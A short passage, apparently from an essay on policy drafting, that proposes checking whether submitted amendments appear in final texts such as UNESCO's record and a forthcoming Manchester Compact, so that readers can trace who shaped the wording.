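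Passing the check shows influence, which may be good or bad. Russia's addition of "on a voluntary basis" is one of the easiest changes to trace in UNESCO's record. Influence can also leave no trace, as when a conversation changes how a drafter thinks about fairness. Well-funded lobbies will find it easier than village councils to submit clearly worded amendments, so drafters who adopt the check should help people with less experience turn a complaint into proposed wording.

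The Manchester Compact is a good text to try this method on because hardly any of it has been written yet. Readers can save the standards that Britain publishes before the Miami summit and compare them with whatever the G20 adopts in 2027. If more precise wording has replaced "what we want" by then, they can look through the submissions for the source of the change.
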